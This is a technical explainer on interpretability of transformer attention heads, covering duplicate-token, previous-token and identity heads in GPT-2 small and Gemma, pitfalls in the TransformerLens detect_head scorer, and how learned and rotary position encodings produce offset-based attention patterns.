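Two simple tests can distinguish a duplicate-token head from a fixed-offset head. One is to run the model on a sequence of independent random tokens, well over 100 tokens long, and measure the mean weight at offset 100. Since almost no tokens repeat, a duplicate-token head should score near zero, while a fixed-offset head should score as high as before. The other is to vary the period, for example by using blocks of 20, 60 and 140 tokens as well as 100. A duplicate-token head's stripe moves with the period, while a fixed-offset head's stripe stays at offset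 100.

Varying the period would also show how well a head finds copies at different distances. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured a duplicate-token score of only 0.133 for L0H1, although Wang and colleagues found that it attends to the repeated name at much shorter distances. The low score would make sense if L0H1 mostly finds nearby copies, but testing one period cannot confirm this, and neither group reports scores for any period other than 100.

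A third check is to place copies at irregular distances. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this check in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* to follow a small two-layer model through training. They generated 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, each starting with a BOS token. They put one copy of a token [A] at a random place in the first half and another in the second half, with a token [B] directly after the first [A]. The other tokens were random, excluding [A] and [B].

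The distance between the two copies therefore varies from a few tokens to more than a hundred, and the tokens before them almost always differ, which removes both coincidences of the doubled block. Each sequence provides only one useful row, compared with 100 for a doubled block, but 10,000 sequences are enough for a stable average. However, Hoogland and colleagues used this design for a score they present as a measure of induction, not to identify duplicate-token heads.

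One can also test for token matching without running any text. Wang and colleagues suggest combining a head's query and key weights with the token embeddings to check whether it is a "collision detector". If it is, the logit between a token and a copy of itself should be much larger than the logit between two different tokens. They also wanted to test their suspicion that the heads copy information about the earlier position, but they did not have time for either test.

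### One cell away from induction

Prefix-matching and duplicate-token scores are easy to confuse. Hoogland and colleagues call their score a prefix-matching score, the name Olsson and colleagues gave to their measure for induction heads. In a sequence [A][B] … [A], an induction head attends from the second [A] to [B]. But in their appendix, Hoogland and colleagues twice describe their score as the attention from the second [A] to the *first* [A], which, read literally, is a duplicate-token score.

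The rest of the paper suggests that the wording is a mistake. If the score ignored [B], there would be little reason to place [B] directly after the first [A] and keep it out of the random filler. The score also rises late in training for two second-layer heads that read from previous-token heads. An induction head normally needs this input, while a duplicate-token head does not. Still, we can't tell from the description alone which cell the code measured.

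On doubled blocks of 100 tokens, the code for the induction and duplicate-token scores may differ only in the offset, which is 99 for induction and 100 for duplicate tokens. Results from Yamagiwa and colleagues provide a quick test of an implementation. On their doubled blocks, the induction head L5H5 in GPT-2 small has an induction score of 0.927, but it is not among the ten heads with the highest duplicate-token scores, the lowest of which is 0.023. If a duplicate-token function gives L5H5 a score near 0.9, the function is reading the wrong diagonal.

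### Why the token itself must not count

$C_i$ includes only positions before *i*. This condition is easy to miss in code, because a mask that compares all pairs of positions also marks the main diagonal, where each token matches itself. Every row then appears to contain a copy. With this error, a head that always attended to the current token would score 1.0 in the nine-position example. The perfect duplicate-token head would score only 3/9, because the one extra match it gains is BOS attending to itself.

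Attention to the current token has its own score, which is the mean weight along the diagonal ($m_0$ in the notation for positional heads).

Heads with a high current-token score are also called identity heads, because an identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a head reads from each token's vector and writes back to the same vector, so it moves almost no information between tokens.

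Like the previous-token score, the current-token score depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.31 on nine tokens but 0.03 on 200.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured both scores on the same doubled blocks, averaging the current-token score over all 200 rows and the duplicate-token score over the second half. Because the weights in each row sum to one, the two averages together bound the attention a head gives to the current token in each half. One can use these bounds to work out what the duplicate-token score would have been if it had included the diagonal by mistake.

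| Head in GPT-2 small | Current-token score | Duplicate-token score | Second-half score if the diagonal counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 0.966 | at most 0.023 | at least 0.93 |
| L0H1 | 0.918 | 0.133 | at least 0.96 |
| L0H5 | 0.639 | 0.703 | at least 0.98 |
| L3H0 | 0.163 | 0.660 | between 0.66 and 0.99 |

L0H3 almost always attends to the current token and gives very little attention to earlier copies of it. If the score included the diagonal, L0H3 would look like an excellent duplicate-token head, perhaps better than L3H0.

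Both of L0H5's scores are high. In the second half, 0.703 of its attention goes to the earlier copy, which leaves at most 0.297 for the current token. Its attention to the current token averages 0.639 over all 200 rows, so it must average at least 0.98 in the first half, where there are almost no copies. L0H5 therefore attends to itself when a token is new and mostly to the earlier copy when there is one. This would be expected of a head that attends to any position with the current token, including its own.

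L0H5's current-token score therefore depends heavily on the input. The first half of a doubled block is a sequence of independent random tokens, and on those alone L0H5 would look like an almost perfect identity head. L3H0, by contrast, gives the current token at most a third of its attention in the first half, where there is no earlier copy to attend to.

### How L4H7 came to light

Researchers have studied identity heads less than previous-token or induction heads, probably because attending to the current token seems so simple. Yamagiwa and colleagues found one, L4H7 in GPT-2 small, by chance while comparing the weights of different heads.

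In GPT-2 small, a token's vector has 768 dimensions, but each head reads from and writes to it through much smaller spaces of 64 dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far two such spaces overlap with the projection kernel:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_k$$

The angles $\theta_k$ come from pairing directions in the two spaces, starting with the most closely aligned pair. The result is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random spaces of this size would score about 5.3.

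They compared the space each head writes to with the spaces that heads in later layers read from, separately for queries, keys and values. They did this for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and drew a diagram of the 20 strongest links of each type. L4H7 was a hub, because many earlier heads write in directions that its value weights read, and many later heads read from the directions it writes to.

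This made them suspect that L4H7 picks up information at a token's position and passes it to later layers at the same position, which would require it to attend to the current token. They then measured its current-token score, which was 0.358, the sixth highest of the 144 heads. The five heads with higher scores are all in the first two layers.

The score supports their guess, but not very strongly. It is about twelve times the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, but L4H7 sends nearly two thirds of its attention to other positions. They describe an identity head as having a nearly diagonal pattern, which fits L0H3 much better than L4H7.

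An attention sink could explain part of the gap. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured an average attention of 0.563 to the first position in layers 4 to 11. If L4H7 gives the first position that much, about four fifths of its remaining attention goes to the current token. Measuring L4H7's attention to the first position on these sequences would test this explanation.

It is also unclear how much the model needs such a relay. A token's vector already carries information from layer to layer without attention heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues say further work would have to separate this from what L4H7 adds. They also found identity heads that look like hubs in another small model, BLOOM-560M, so the combination is at least not unique to GPT-2 small.

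## How the TransformerLens head detector computes a score

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for studying the inner workings of language models, includes a function called `detect_head` that takes a model, a text and the name of a pattern, and returns one score per head. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), a test report from the day version 3.0 came out, prints the whole source file. Depending on the options chosen, the same head can score anywhere from −0.37 to 1.00 on a six-token text.

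### From a text to a target table

`detect_head` first converts the text to tokens, normally with a BOS token in front. The code counts positions from zero, so BOS is at position 0.

Next it builds a table the same shape as an attention pattern, with a 1 in every cell where the head should attend and a 0 everywhere else. The library's name for this is a "detection pattern", but "target table" is harder to confuse with the head's own pattern. For a previous-token head, the 1s are on the diagonal just below the main diagonal, so the table depends only on the length of the text.

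The duplicate-token table also depends on the tokens. The code builds a square matrix in which every row is the whole text, then compares it with its transpose. The cell in row *i* and column *j* matches if positions *i* and *j* hold the same token. The code then sets the main diagonal and everything above it to zero. Zeroing the diagonal excludes identity heads such as L0H3.

Take "lamp seven lamp blue lamp", with BOS in front and one token per word. The duplicate-token table has a single 1 in row 3, for the first "lamp", and two in row 5, for the first and second. (Shifting this table one column to the right gives the table for induction heads.)

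Users can also supply their own table. In either case, the text must be at least two tokens long and strictly shorter than the model's context window. GPT-2 small has a 1,024-token window, so the detector accepts at most 1,023 tokens for it.

The function then runs the model once on the text and compares each head's attention pattern with the table. If the user asks for only some heads, the others keep a placeholder score of −1.

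### Two ways to compare

The user can choose between two measures. With $a_{ij}$ for the attention weights, $T_{ij}$ for the target table and *N* for the number of tokens, they are

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,T_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}}, \qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \left|a_{ij} - T_{ij}\right|$$

With a table of zeros and ones, the default measure, "mul", is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the marked cells. That total is *N* when every row sums to one and the user has excluded nothing. In that case, "mul" for previous-token heads is the previous-token score multiplied by (*N* − 1)/*N*. For duplicate-token heads, it is the average attention to earlier copies over all rows, including rows for tokens with no earlier copy.

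The other measure, "abs", adds up the differences between the two tables. TransformerLens' documentation page, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, describes this as the mean difference per cell, but the code multiplies that mean by *N*, which makes it a mean per row. Without this multiplication, every head would score close to 1 on a long text, because nearly all of a table's *N*² cells are close to zero in both the pattern and the target.

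The documentation suggests "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, because "abs" can test a prediction about proportions. For example, a head might always split its attention equally between the current token and the previous one. A table with ones at offsets 0 and 1 gives this head a "mul" score of 1, and the same score to a head that attends only to the previous token. If those cells contain 0.5 instead and the text is long, "abs" gives the splitting head about 1 and the other head about 0.

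With the built-in tables, though, "abs" adds no precision at all. Write *M* for the attention on the marked cells and *K* for the number of marked cells. The marked cells fall short of 1 by *K* − *M* in total, and the unmarked cells exceed 0 by *N* − *M*, so if the user excludes nothing,

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{N + K - 2M}{N} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{K}{N}$$

For a given text, *K*/*N* is the same for every head, so the two measures rank the heads in the same order, although the code rounds "abs" to three decimals, which can create ties. For the previous-token table, *K*/*N* is just under 1, so a head with half its attention on the previous token has an "abs" of about zero.

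"abs" scores can be misleading for duplicate-token heads. Each row of attention sums to one, but the target table has a 1 for every earlier copy of a token, so no head can match a row with more than one copy. In "the cat saw the dog and the bird", with BOS in front, the table has three ones, and two of them are in the row for the third "the". On this sentence, a perfect duplicate-token head scores 0.22 under "mul" and 0.11 under "abs".

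More repetition makes this worse. If BOS is followed by the same token five times, the table has ten ones, and a perfect duplicate-token head scores −0.33. A head that attends only to BOS scores −1.67, below the −1 that the documentation gives as the worst possible score. A user could divide each row of the table by its number of copies, but doing so assumes the head spreads its attention evenly over them.

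### Six positions

The effect of excluding BOS is easiest to see on a very short text, with five tokens after BOS. Compare a perfect previous-token head with a sink-heavy head that, from position 2 on, gives 0.9 of its attention to BOS and 0.1 to the previous token. At position 1, BOS is the previous token, so both heads give it all of their attention. This is the sink-heavy head's pattern, with the cells that the target table marks in bold:

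| query ↓ / key → | 0 BOS | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 blue | 4 cart | 5 moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 BOS | 1 | | | | | |
| 1 lamp | **1** | 0 | | | | |
| 2 seven | 0.9 | **0.1** | 0 | | | |
| 3 blue | 0.9 | 0 | **0.1** | 0 | | |
| 4 cart | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **0.1** | 0 | |
| 5 moon | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.1** | 0 |

The two heads score as follows:

| Setting | Perfect head | Sink-heavy head | What it asks |
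|---|---|---|---|
| "mul" | 0.83 | 0.23 | What share of all attention goes to the previous token? |
| "mul", BOS excluded | 1.00 | 1.00 | What share of the attention that is not on BOS goes to the previous token? |
| "abs" | 0.83 | −0.37 | How closely does the whole pattern match the table? |
| "abs", BOS excluded | 1.00 | 0.40 | How closely does it match outside the BOS column? |

Without the exclusion, even the perfect head scores only 5/6, because BOS can attend only to itself and so just five of the head's six units of attention are on marked cells.

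The sink-heavy head has 1.4 of its 6 units of attention on marked cells, so its score is 0.23. Excluding BOS under "mul" sets the first column of the attention pattern to zero. That leaves 0.4 units, all on the previous token, so the score becomes 0.4/0.4, or 1.

Under "abs", row 0 is off by 1. Rows 2 to 5 are each off by 0.9 twice, once for the excess on BOS and once for the shortfall on the previous token. The differences add up to 8.2, so the score is 1 − 8.2/6, or −0.37. Excluding BOS removes the differences in the first column but leaves the four shortfalls, which total 3.6. The code still divides by 6, so the score is 1 − 3.6/6, or 0.40.

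The same option therefore does two different things. Under "mul" a head pays nothing for the attention it sends to BOS, while under "abs" it still pays for what the previous token did not get. A head that gave BOS 0.999 and the previous token 0.001 would also score 1.00 under "mul" with BOS excluded. (If a head had no attention left at all, the code would divide zero by zero.)

Whether this leniency is reasonable depends on the head. For the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, a high score with BOS excluded fairly describes what the head does when active. But a head that gives the previous token only 0.1 in every row gets the same score. Reporting the head's average attention to BOS with the score would at least show how little attention the score is based on.

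Some of these numbers also depend heavily on the text being short. In row 1, which is one of six rows, the sink-heavy head's attention to BOS counts fully toward its score. On a 200-token text, the same head scores 0.10 under "mul" and −0.79 under "abs". With BOS excluded, it scores 0.11 under "abs" and still scores 1.00 under "mul".

The exclusion removes the first column, whatever token is there. If a user has configured the model not to add a BOS token, the exclusion discards attention to the first real token of the text.

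### Excluding the current token

Excluding BOS helps more with duplicate-token heads, because so much of their spare attention goes to BOS. In the nine-position sentence about the cat, it raises the "mul" score of a perfect duplicate-token head from 0.22 to 1.00, but that of a head that spreads its attention evenly only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Other heads attend to the current token when they find no copy, and `detect_head` has a second option for these, which clears the main diagonal in the same way. The scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues measured on doubled blocks of 100 random tokens are enough to work out roughly what this option would do to three heads in GPT-2 small:

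| Head | Attention to the copy, second half only | "mul" | "mul", current token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.703 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| L3H0 | 0.660 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| L0H1 | 0.133 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The plain "mul" score is half the average over the second half of the rows, because rows in the first half have no earlier copy to attend to. Excluding the current token changes how the heads rank. L0H1 then scores twice as high as L3H0, although it gives the earlier copy only a fifth as much attention, because nearly all of its attention goes to the current token and most of the rest goes to the copy. In the first half, L3H0 gives much of its attention to tokens other than the current one, and that attention stays in the denominator.

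With the exclusion, the score describes L0H5 well but overstates a weak effect in L0H1. Wang and colleagues average only the rows whose token has an earlier copy, which avoids both problems, but `detect_head` has no option to skip rows.

### Settings that disappear

`detect_head` accepts a single text or a list of texts. If the user gives a list and names a built-in pattern, the function calls itself once for each text and averages the results. These inner calls pass on only the model, the text and the name of the pattern, so they use the default settings instead of the user's exclusions, choice of measure and selection of heads.

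If a user requests "abs" with BOS excluded and passes ten six-token texts on which a head behaves like the sink-heavy one, the function returns 0.23 instead of 0.40, without a warning. The safe method is to call `detect_head` on each text separately with the full settings, then average the scores.

The project's automated tests run this line. The coverage report for version 3.0 shows that they cover 96% of the file and miss only two branches, neither of which is this one. Coverage records only whether a line ran, and this line runs without an error.

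A second problem is that the detector can alter the cache, the stored record of a model's internal values on a text. A user who has already run the model can pass in the cache to save time. Under "mul", however, the exclusions write zeros directly into the cached attention pattern, so any later analysis with the same cache uses the altered pattern.

In the six-position example, a "mul" call with BOS excluded leaves zeros in the first column of the sink-heavy head's cached attention pattern. A second "mul" call on the same cache, without exclusions, then gives 1.00 instead of 0.23, and an "abs" call gives 0.23 instead of −0.37. A plot of the cached pattern would show no attention sink, and a reader could easily mistake this for a real property of the head.

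This doesn't happen under "abs", where the exclusions change only a temporary table of differences. It also causes no trouble if `detect_head` runs the model again each time. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to pass in a copy of the cache.

Both behaviours are probably older than version 3.0, since TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2025), a test report from fourteen months earlier, also counts 84 statements in the file. The documentation for `detect_head` mentions neither behaviour.

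### Random tokens have to pass through text

`detect_head` takes text, so random token IDs have to be decoded first. The function then tokenises the text again, and the new tokens may differ from the originals. For example, if a random draw puts the token "lamp" directly before the token "s", the tokenizer might turn "lamps" into a single token. Some GPT-2 tokens hold only part of a character and cannot be recovered from the decoded text.

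A doubled block of 100 tokens can therefore have a different length after the round trip. The score is still correct for the text the model received, because the function builds the duplicate-token table from the new tokens. But the input is no longer a uniform random draw, the repeat period may not be 100 tokens, and tokens may have merged where the two blocks meet. Comparing the token IDs before and after the round trip shows whether any of this has happened.

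One can also compute the same two measures on exactly the tokens one drew, without passing in text, by calling the underlying functions separately. The functions that build the tables take token IDs directly, and `compute_head_attention_similarity_score` compares any attention pattern with any table.

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* avoids the problem in its search for induction heads. It draws ten sequences of 50 random token numbers, repeats each one, and feeds the numbers directly to the model. A short function then averages the diagonal 49 positions back in each attention pattern. Averaging the diagonal 1 position back would instead give the previous-token score, and averaging the one 50 positions back would give the duplicate-token score.

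The diagonal has 51 entries. The first is the attention from the last token of the first copy of the block to position 0, although a comment in that code describes the diagonal as having entries only for the second copy. A head that attends only to the first position would score about 0.02 from this entry alone, which is harmless for finding strong induction heads. The diagonal 50 positions back has exactly 50 entries, all in the second copy.

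### Support for newer models

`detect_head` was written for `HookedTransformer`, the library's own reimplementation of the models it supports. Version 3.0 introduced a replacement, `TransformerBridge`, which wraps the original model code. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that `TransformerBridge` supports 48 architectures. Larson expects `HookedTransformer` to be removed in the next major version.

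The type hint in `detect_head` still names `HookedTransformer`, but Python does not enforce type hints. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the bridge keeps the methods that `detect_head` uses to convert text to tokens and store the model's internal values. The function should therefore work on a bridged model, though it is worth checking one head's score against a diagonal average first.

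The bridge also leaves a model's weights unchanged, while `HookedTransformer` rearranges them when it loads the model. The rearrangement is meant to preserve what the model computes, so it should change attention weights only by rounding error.

### Simpler detectors and HeadVis

For a previous-token head, a table of ones is more machinery than necessary. ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, teaches students to find heads with short detectors of their own. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, an unofficial companion to the course, uses the plain diagonal average for previous-token heads. In PyTorch, the library most researchers use for this work, the common averages take one line each:

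- previous token: `pattern.diagonal(-1).mean()`
- current token: `pattern.diagonal().mean()`
- first token: `pattern[:, 0].mean()`

On the six-position text, the first line gives the perfect head 1.00 because the diagonal has five entries and excludes row 0. The sink-heavy head gets 1.4/5, or 0.28, compared with 0.23 from `detect_head`. The third line gives the sink-heavy head 0.93, which clearly shows its main behaviour. These one-line scores are easier to check than `detect_head` and have no hidden settings. They can't find copies at irregular distances, so the target table is better for duplicate-token heads in ordinary text.

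*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that uses scores as a starting point for browsing, so they only have to be good enough to suggest where to look. The tool opens with a scatter plot in which every dot is a head. The user chooses what each axis and the colour represent, such as the layer or one of several computed metrics, then clicks on a head at one of the extremes to see the texts on which it is most active.

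The tool's induction score works much like a target table but has a different denominator. It averages a head's attention over all the query and key pairs in ordinary text that fit the pattern, which is *M*/*K* in the notation above, while "mul" is *M*/*N*. The same formula applied to duplicate tokens would give the perfect head 2/3 on the sentence about the cat, compared with 0.22 from "mul" and 1 from an average over the rows with a copy. A head loses score for every copy it ignores, even if it puts all its attention on another copy.

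The code release, Anthropic's *headvis*, lists an induction score, a previous-token score and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It also lists three metrics computed from the logits, before the softmax. Users have to write the code that computes all of these for their own model, following a detailed specification, and the release suggests having Claude write it. The specification excludes both row 0 and column 0 from the search for a head's largest attention weight. Excluding BOS in `detect_head` removes only column 0, but in a causal model this removes the same weights, because the only unmasked cell in row 0 is also in column 0.

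Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, has already run the calculation for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the site's "Head Finder", which lists the heads that score highest on a chosen metric. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis* panel for Llama 3.3 70B offers four metrics: induction, previous token, entropy and self-attention, which appears to be the current-token score. There is no duplicate-token score, so anyone looking for duplicate-token heads in these models has to compute one separately.

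## How heads come to produce these patterns

Predicting a head's score on new inputs requires knowing what makes the head attend where it does. The words in the text should hardly affect the score if the head finds the previous token from its position alone, but they may affect it a good deal if the head relies on information that earlier heads have written. Previous-token heads differ between models because models represent position differently.

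### Positions without tokens

The simplest case is a head in the first layer (layer 0) of a model with learned position embeddings. Such a model stores one vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. The head reads only this sum.

In the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell separates the effects of position and token embeddings on a previous-token head. The head is L0H3 in the two-layer attention-only transformer that comes with TransformerLens (unrelated to the identity head L0H3 in GPT-2 small). Farrell ran it on random tokens with only the position embeddings, with only the token embeddings, and with both, and plotted the attention from position 8, counting from zero.

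With only position embeddings as input, the logit was highest at position 7, followed by positions 6 and 8, which were about equal. After the softmax, position 7 had nearly all the attention. With only token embeddings, the logits were roughly equal everywhere except at the BOS token, which received all the attention. With both, the attention went mostly to BOS and position 7, with about 0.07 each on positions 6 and 8. So the position embeddings select the previous token, and the token embeddings mostly blur that selection. These results are averages over random tokens, so they don't show whether particular tokens disturb the head more than others.

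A second head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two back. With only position embeddings as input, it gives that token 0.59 of its attention, the previous token 0.28, and the token three back about 0.10. Adding token embeddings to the input spreads its attention over roughly the last five positions.

Position 0 is an exception, since L0H3 fails to attend from position 1 to position 0 when given position embeddings alone. Farrell also found that the model's induction circuit fails when the first [A] of a sequence [A][B] … [A] is at position 0, where BOS would normally be, with the average probability of [B] dropping from 0.055 to 0.0000072. The two failures may have different causes, but both are a good reason to keep the BOS token when scoring a model trained with one.

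### Blurring GPT-2's positions

GPT-2 small also has 1,024 learned position embeddings, which form a helix when plotted along their three main directions. Its previous-token heads may use neighbouring points on this helix. Averaging the embeddings in groups of ten tests this, because all ten positions in a group then have the same embedding.

The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 barely change, and the model's output is nearly the same. The model can still copy words in the right order with over 99% confidence. Performance starts to degrade only with groups of about 50 or 100. These heads therefore don't get the exact order of neighbouring tokens from the original embeddings.

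The causal mask is another source of positional information. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly attends to one more token at each successive position, so its output varies with position. Early heads of this kind add new position signals to the residual stream.

To isolate those signals, one can run GPT-2 small on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average vector at a chosen layer. Since every token is the same, the remainder can only reflect position. It forms another helix, in nearly the same directions as the first but with a different shape. The choice of repeated token makes almost no difference. Averaging these later signals in groups of ten, just before L2H2 reads them, badly damages L2H2's pattern. Blurring the original embeddings left the pattern intact because the early layers restored the missing detail.

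### Suppressing the current token

L2H2 attends most to the previous token because its logits combine two patterns. Near the current position, the logits rise from earlier tokens to later ones, and they would keep rising past the current token if the causal mask did not remove everything after it. This pattern alone would give the current token the highest logit. But L2H2 also gives a low logit to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, which leaves the previous token with the highest logit.

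In a hypothetical example with four available tokens, position adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the logits, and a match with the current token subtracts 3.

| | Three back | Two back | Previous | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, all tokens different | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Logit, previous token same as current | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

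The last two rows show the weakness of this method. In "had had", the previous token also matches the current one, so it gets the same penalty, and most of the attention moves to the token before the pair.

At least five other early heads (L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) suppress the current token in the same way. Like L2H2, they have fairly messy patterns, with some attention on tokens other than the previous one.

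### L4H11 as an aggregator

L4H11 has a much cleaner pattern than these heads, and it stands out from all the others even though 69 of the model's 144 heads have their highest mean weight at offset 1. Its logits have a high line at offset 1, while those of the early heads have a low line at offset 0.

A head can easily raise or lower the logit of a token that matches the current one, but there is no equally direct way to pick out the token before it. L4H11 seems to do this by combining signals that the six early heads have already written. Two interventions support this account:

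- Averaging the later position signals in groups of ten just before L4H11 reads them does little damage, although the same treatment badly damages L2H2. By layer 4 the early heads have already used those signals.
- Preventing every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern, even with the position embeddings intact.

The second intervention blocks the evenly spread heads and the early previous-token heads together. The result is good evidence that L4H11 depends on earlier attention, but weaker evidence that it depends on those six heads in particular.

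L4H11 also has trouble when two adjacent tokens are identical. This fits the aggregator account, because the early heads suppress the previous token in exactly those cases and so give L4H11 a poor signal.

A further experiment redirected L4H11's attention in a prompt where GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated phrase. The model normally gives "turtle", the word that followed "ninja" earlier, a probability of 99%. The experiment changed L4H11's pattern so that the record of "ninja" went to "pirate" instead, and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65% and that of "turtle" fell to 26%. Without the doubling, the probabilities changed little, probably because later layers also read the early heads directly. The head with the highest previous-token score is therefore not the model's only source of information about previous tokens.

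### Rotating queries and keys

Recent models such as Gemma and Llama 3 use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position to a token's vector. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own rotation speed, or frequency. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. When the head multiplies a query with a key, only the difference between their rotations affects the result, so position affects the logit only through the offset between the two tokens.

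*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) shows how to build a previous-token head from this. Every token has the same query and the same key, and the key is the query rotated one step ahead. RoPE rotates the key at position *i* − 1 by another *i* − 1 steps, for a total of *i*, so it lines up exactly with the query at position *i*. Every other key is at least one step out of line. Increasing the vectors' norms widens the gap between the previous token's logit and the others, so its attention weight can be made arbitrarily close to 1 on texts up to a given length.

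Changing the initial angle between query and key can place the attention peak at any other offset. This is evidence against the common explanation that RoPE helps because it weakens attention with distance. Barbero and colleagues show that attention weakens with distance when queries and keys start out aligned, but not when they are random vectors.

They also prove that a head working alone, with no position encoding, cannot be a reliable previous-token head. In the sequence BOS, *x*, *x*, the two copies of *x* have the same key, so they get the same logit and neither can get more than half of the attention. The proof doesn't cover heads in deeper layers, which can use the outputs of earlier heads, as L4H11 does.

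Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in the queries and keys of a trained model, Gemma 7B, on ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair's length limits how much it can affect the logit. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using the fastest pairs. One is a current-token head and the other is a previous-token head, and their queries and keys closely resemble the construction in the proof. Cheng and colleagues list L0H4 and L0H7 in the same model as top heads at offsets 0 and 1. These are probably the same two heads, numbered from zero, though neither paper says so.

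The apostrophe head's fast pairs make it attend to an apostrophe only when that is the previous token. When the previous token is something else, a band of slow pairs seems to direct the head's attention to BOS.

### A sum of cosines

In the construction, all tokens have exactly the same query and the same key. Cheng and colleagues found that real heads come close to this. For slash-dominant heads in Gemma 7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they measured the share of the queries' total squared length, before rotation, that lies along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. In Gemma's L0H7, the share is 89% for queries and 94% for keys, compared with 34% for the vectors that the head reads. In each model, the average share for slash-dominant heads with small offsets is over 90% for queries, keys or both.

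If queries and keys are the same for every token, the logit depends only on the offset:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell\,\Delta + \varphi_\ell), \qquad \Delta = i - j$$

Here $\theta_\ell$ is the frequency of pair $\ell$, $A_\ell$ is its amplitude and $\varphi_\ell$ is its phase. The formula does not depend on the tokens. The logit peaks at the offset where the cosines with large $A_\ell$ reach their maximum together.

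To illustrate this, take a head with three pairs, each with a strength of 6 and a head start that puts its maximum at offset 1. With ten tokens available, at offsets 0 to 9, the attention weights are:

| Pairs in use | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian per token | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 radians per token | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
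| 0.001 radians per token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fastest-rotating pair distinguishes the previous token from its neighbours, but it completes a rotation about every 6.3 tokens, so it has a second peak at offset 7. The next pair has no second peak in this range, but it hardly separates adjacent tokens. The sum of the two has one clear peak. The slowest pair adds almost the same amount to every logit, so it has almost no effect on the attention pattern.

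Cheng and colleagues tested which frequencies matter by leaving about a tenth of the pairs unrotated, taken from the fastest, middle or slowest third. These are the average slash scores at offset 1 for four of their heads:

| Head | All pairs rotated | Some fast pairs unrotated | Some middle pairs unrotated | Some slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
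| Llama3 L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

They conclude that high and medium frequencies work together, with the high ones mattering most. The medium ones seem to do very little to pick out the previous token, which makes sense because the middle third of the frequencies in Llama 3 starts at about 0.01 radians per token. A pair of dimensions rotating at that rate needs hundreds of tokens to complete a circle, so it can help separate the previous token from one 200 positions back, but not from the one next to it.

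Oddly, the score of L13H3 falls by the same amount whichever group of frequencies is altered, and a few other Gemma heads behave similarly. At offset 4, the score of Gemma's L0H1 even rises from 0.101 to about 0.17 in all three cases. The test is therefore weak evidence of which frequencies matter for these heads.

Cheng and colleagues also traced why the queries and keys are so uniform in layer 0. In Gemma and Llama3, the token embeddings all lean in a common direction, which the head's weights pick out. Qwen2.5 instead adds a large constant vector to every query and key. Cheng and colleagues did not establish the cause in later layers.

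### The same offset in longer texts

The cosine formula does not depend on text length, so the peak should stay at the same offset in longer texts. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, tested this by training one-head models on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With RoPE, the largest average attention weight stayed at the correct offset at every length up to 48 tokens. With learned position embeddings, the head kept attending to positions inside the training range, and accuracy on longer sequences was about 0.07, close to the 0.05 expected by chance.

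The peak doesn't move, but it shrinks in longer sequences because more tokens share the attention. The curve Singh and colleagues fitted for copying the previous token gives an attention weight of 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48. A previous-token score can therefore fall with length even when the mechanism is unchanged.

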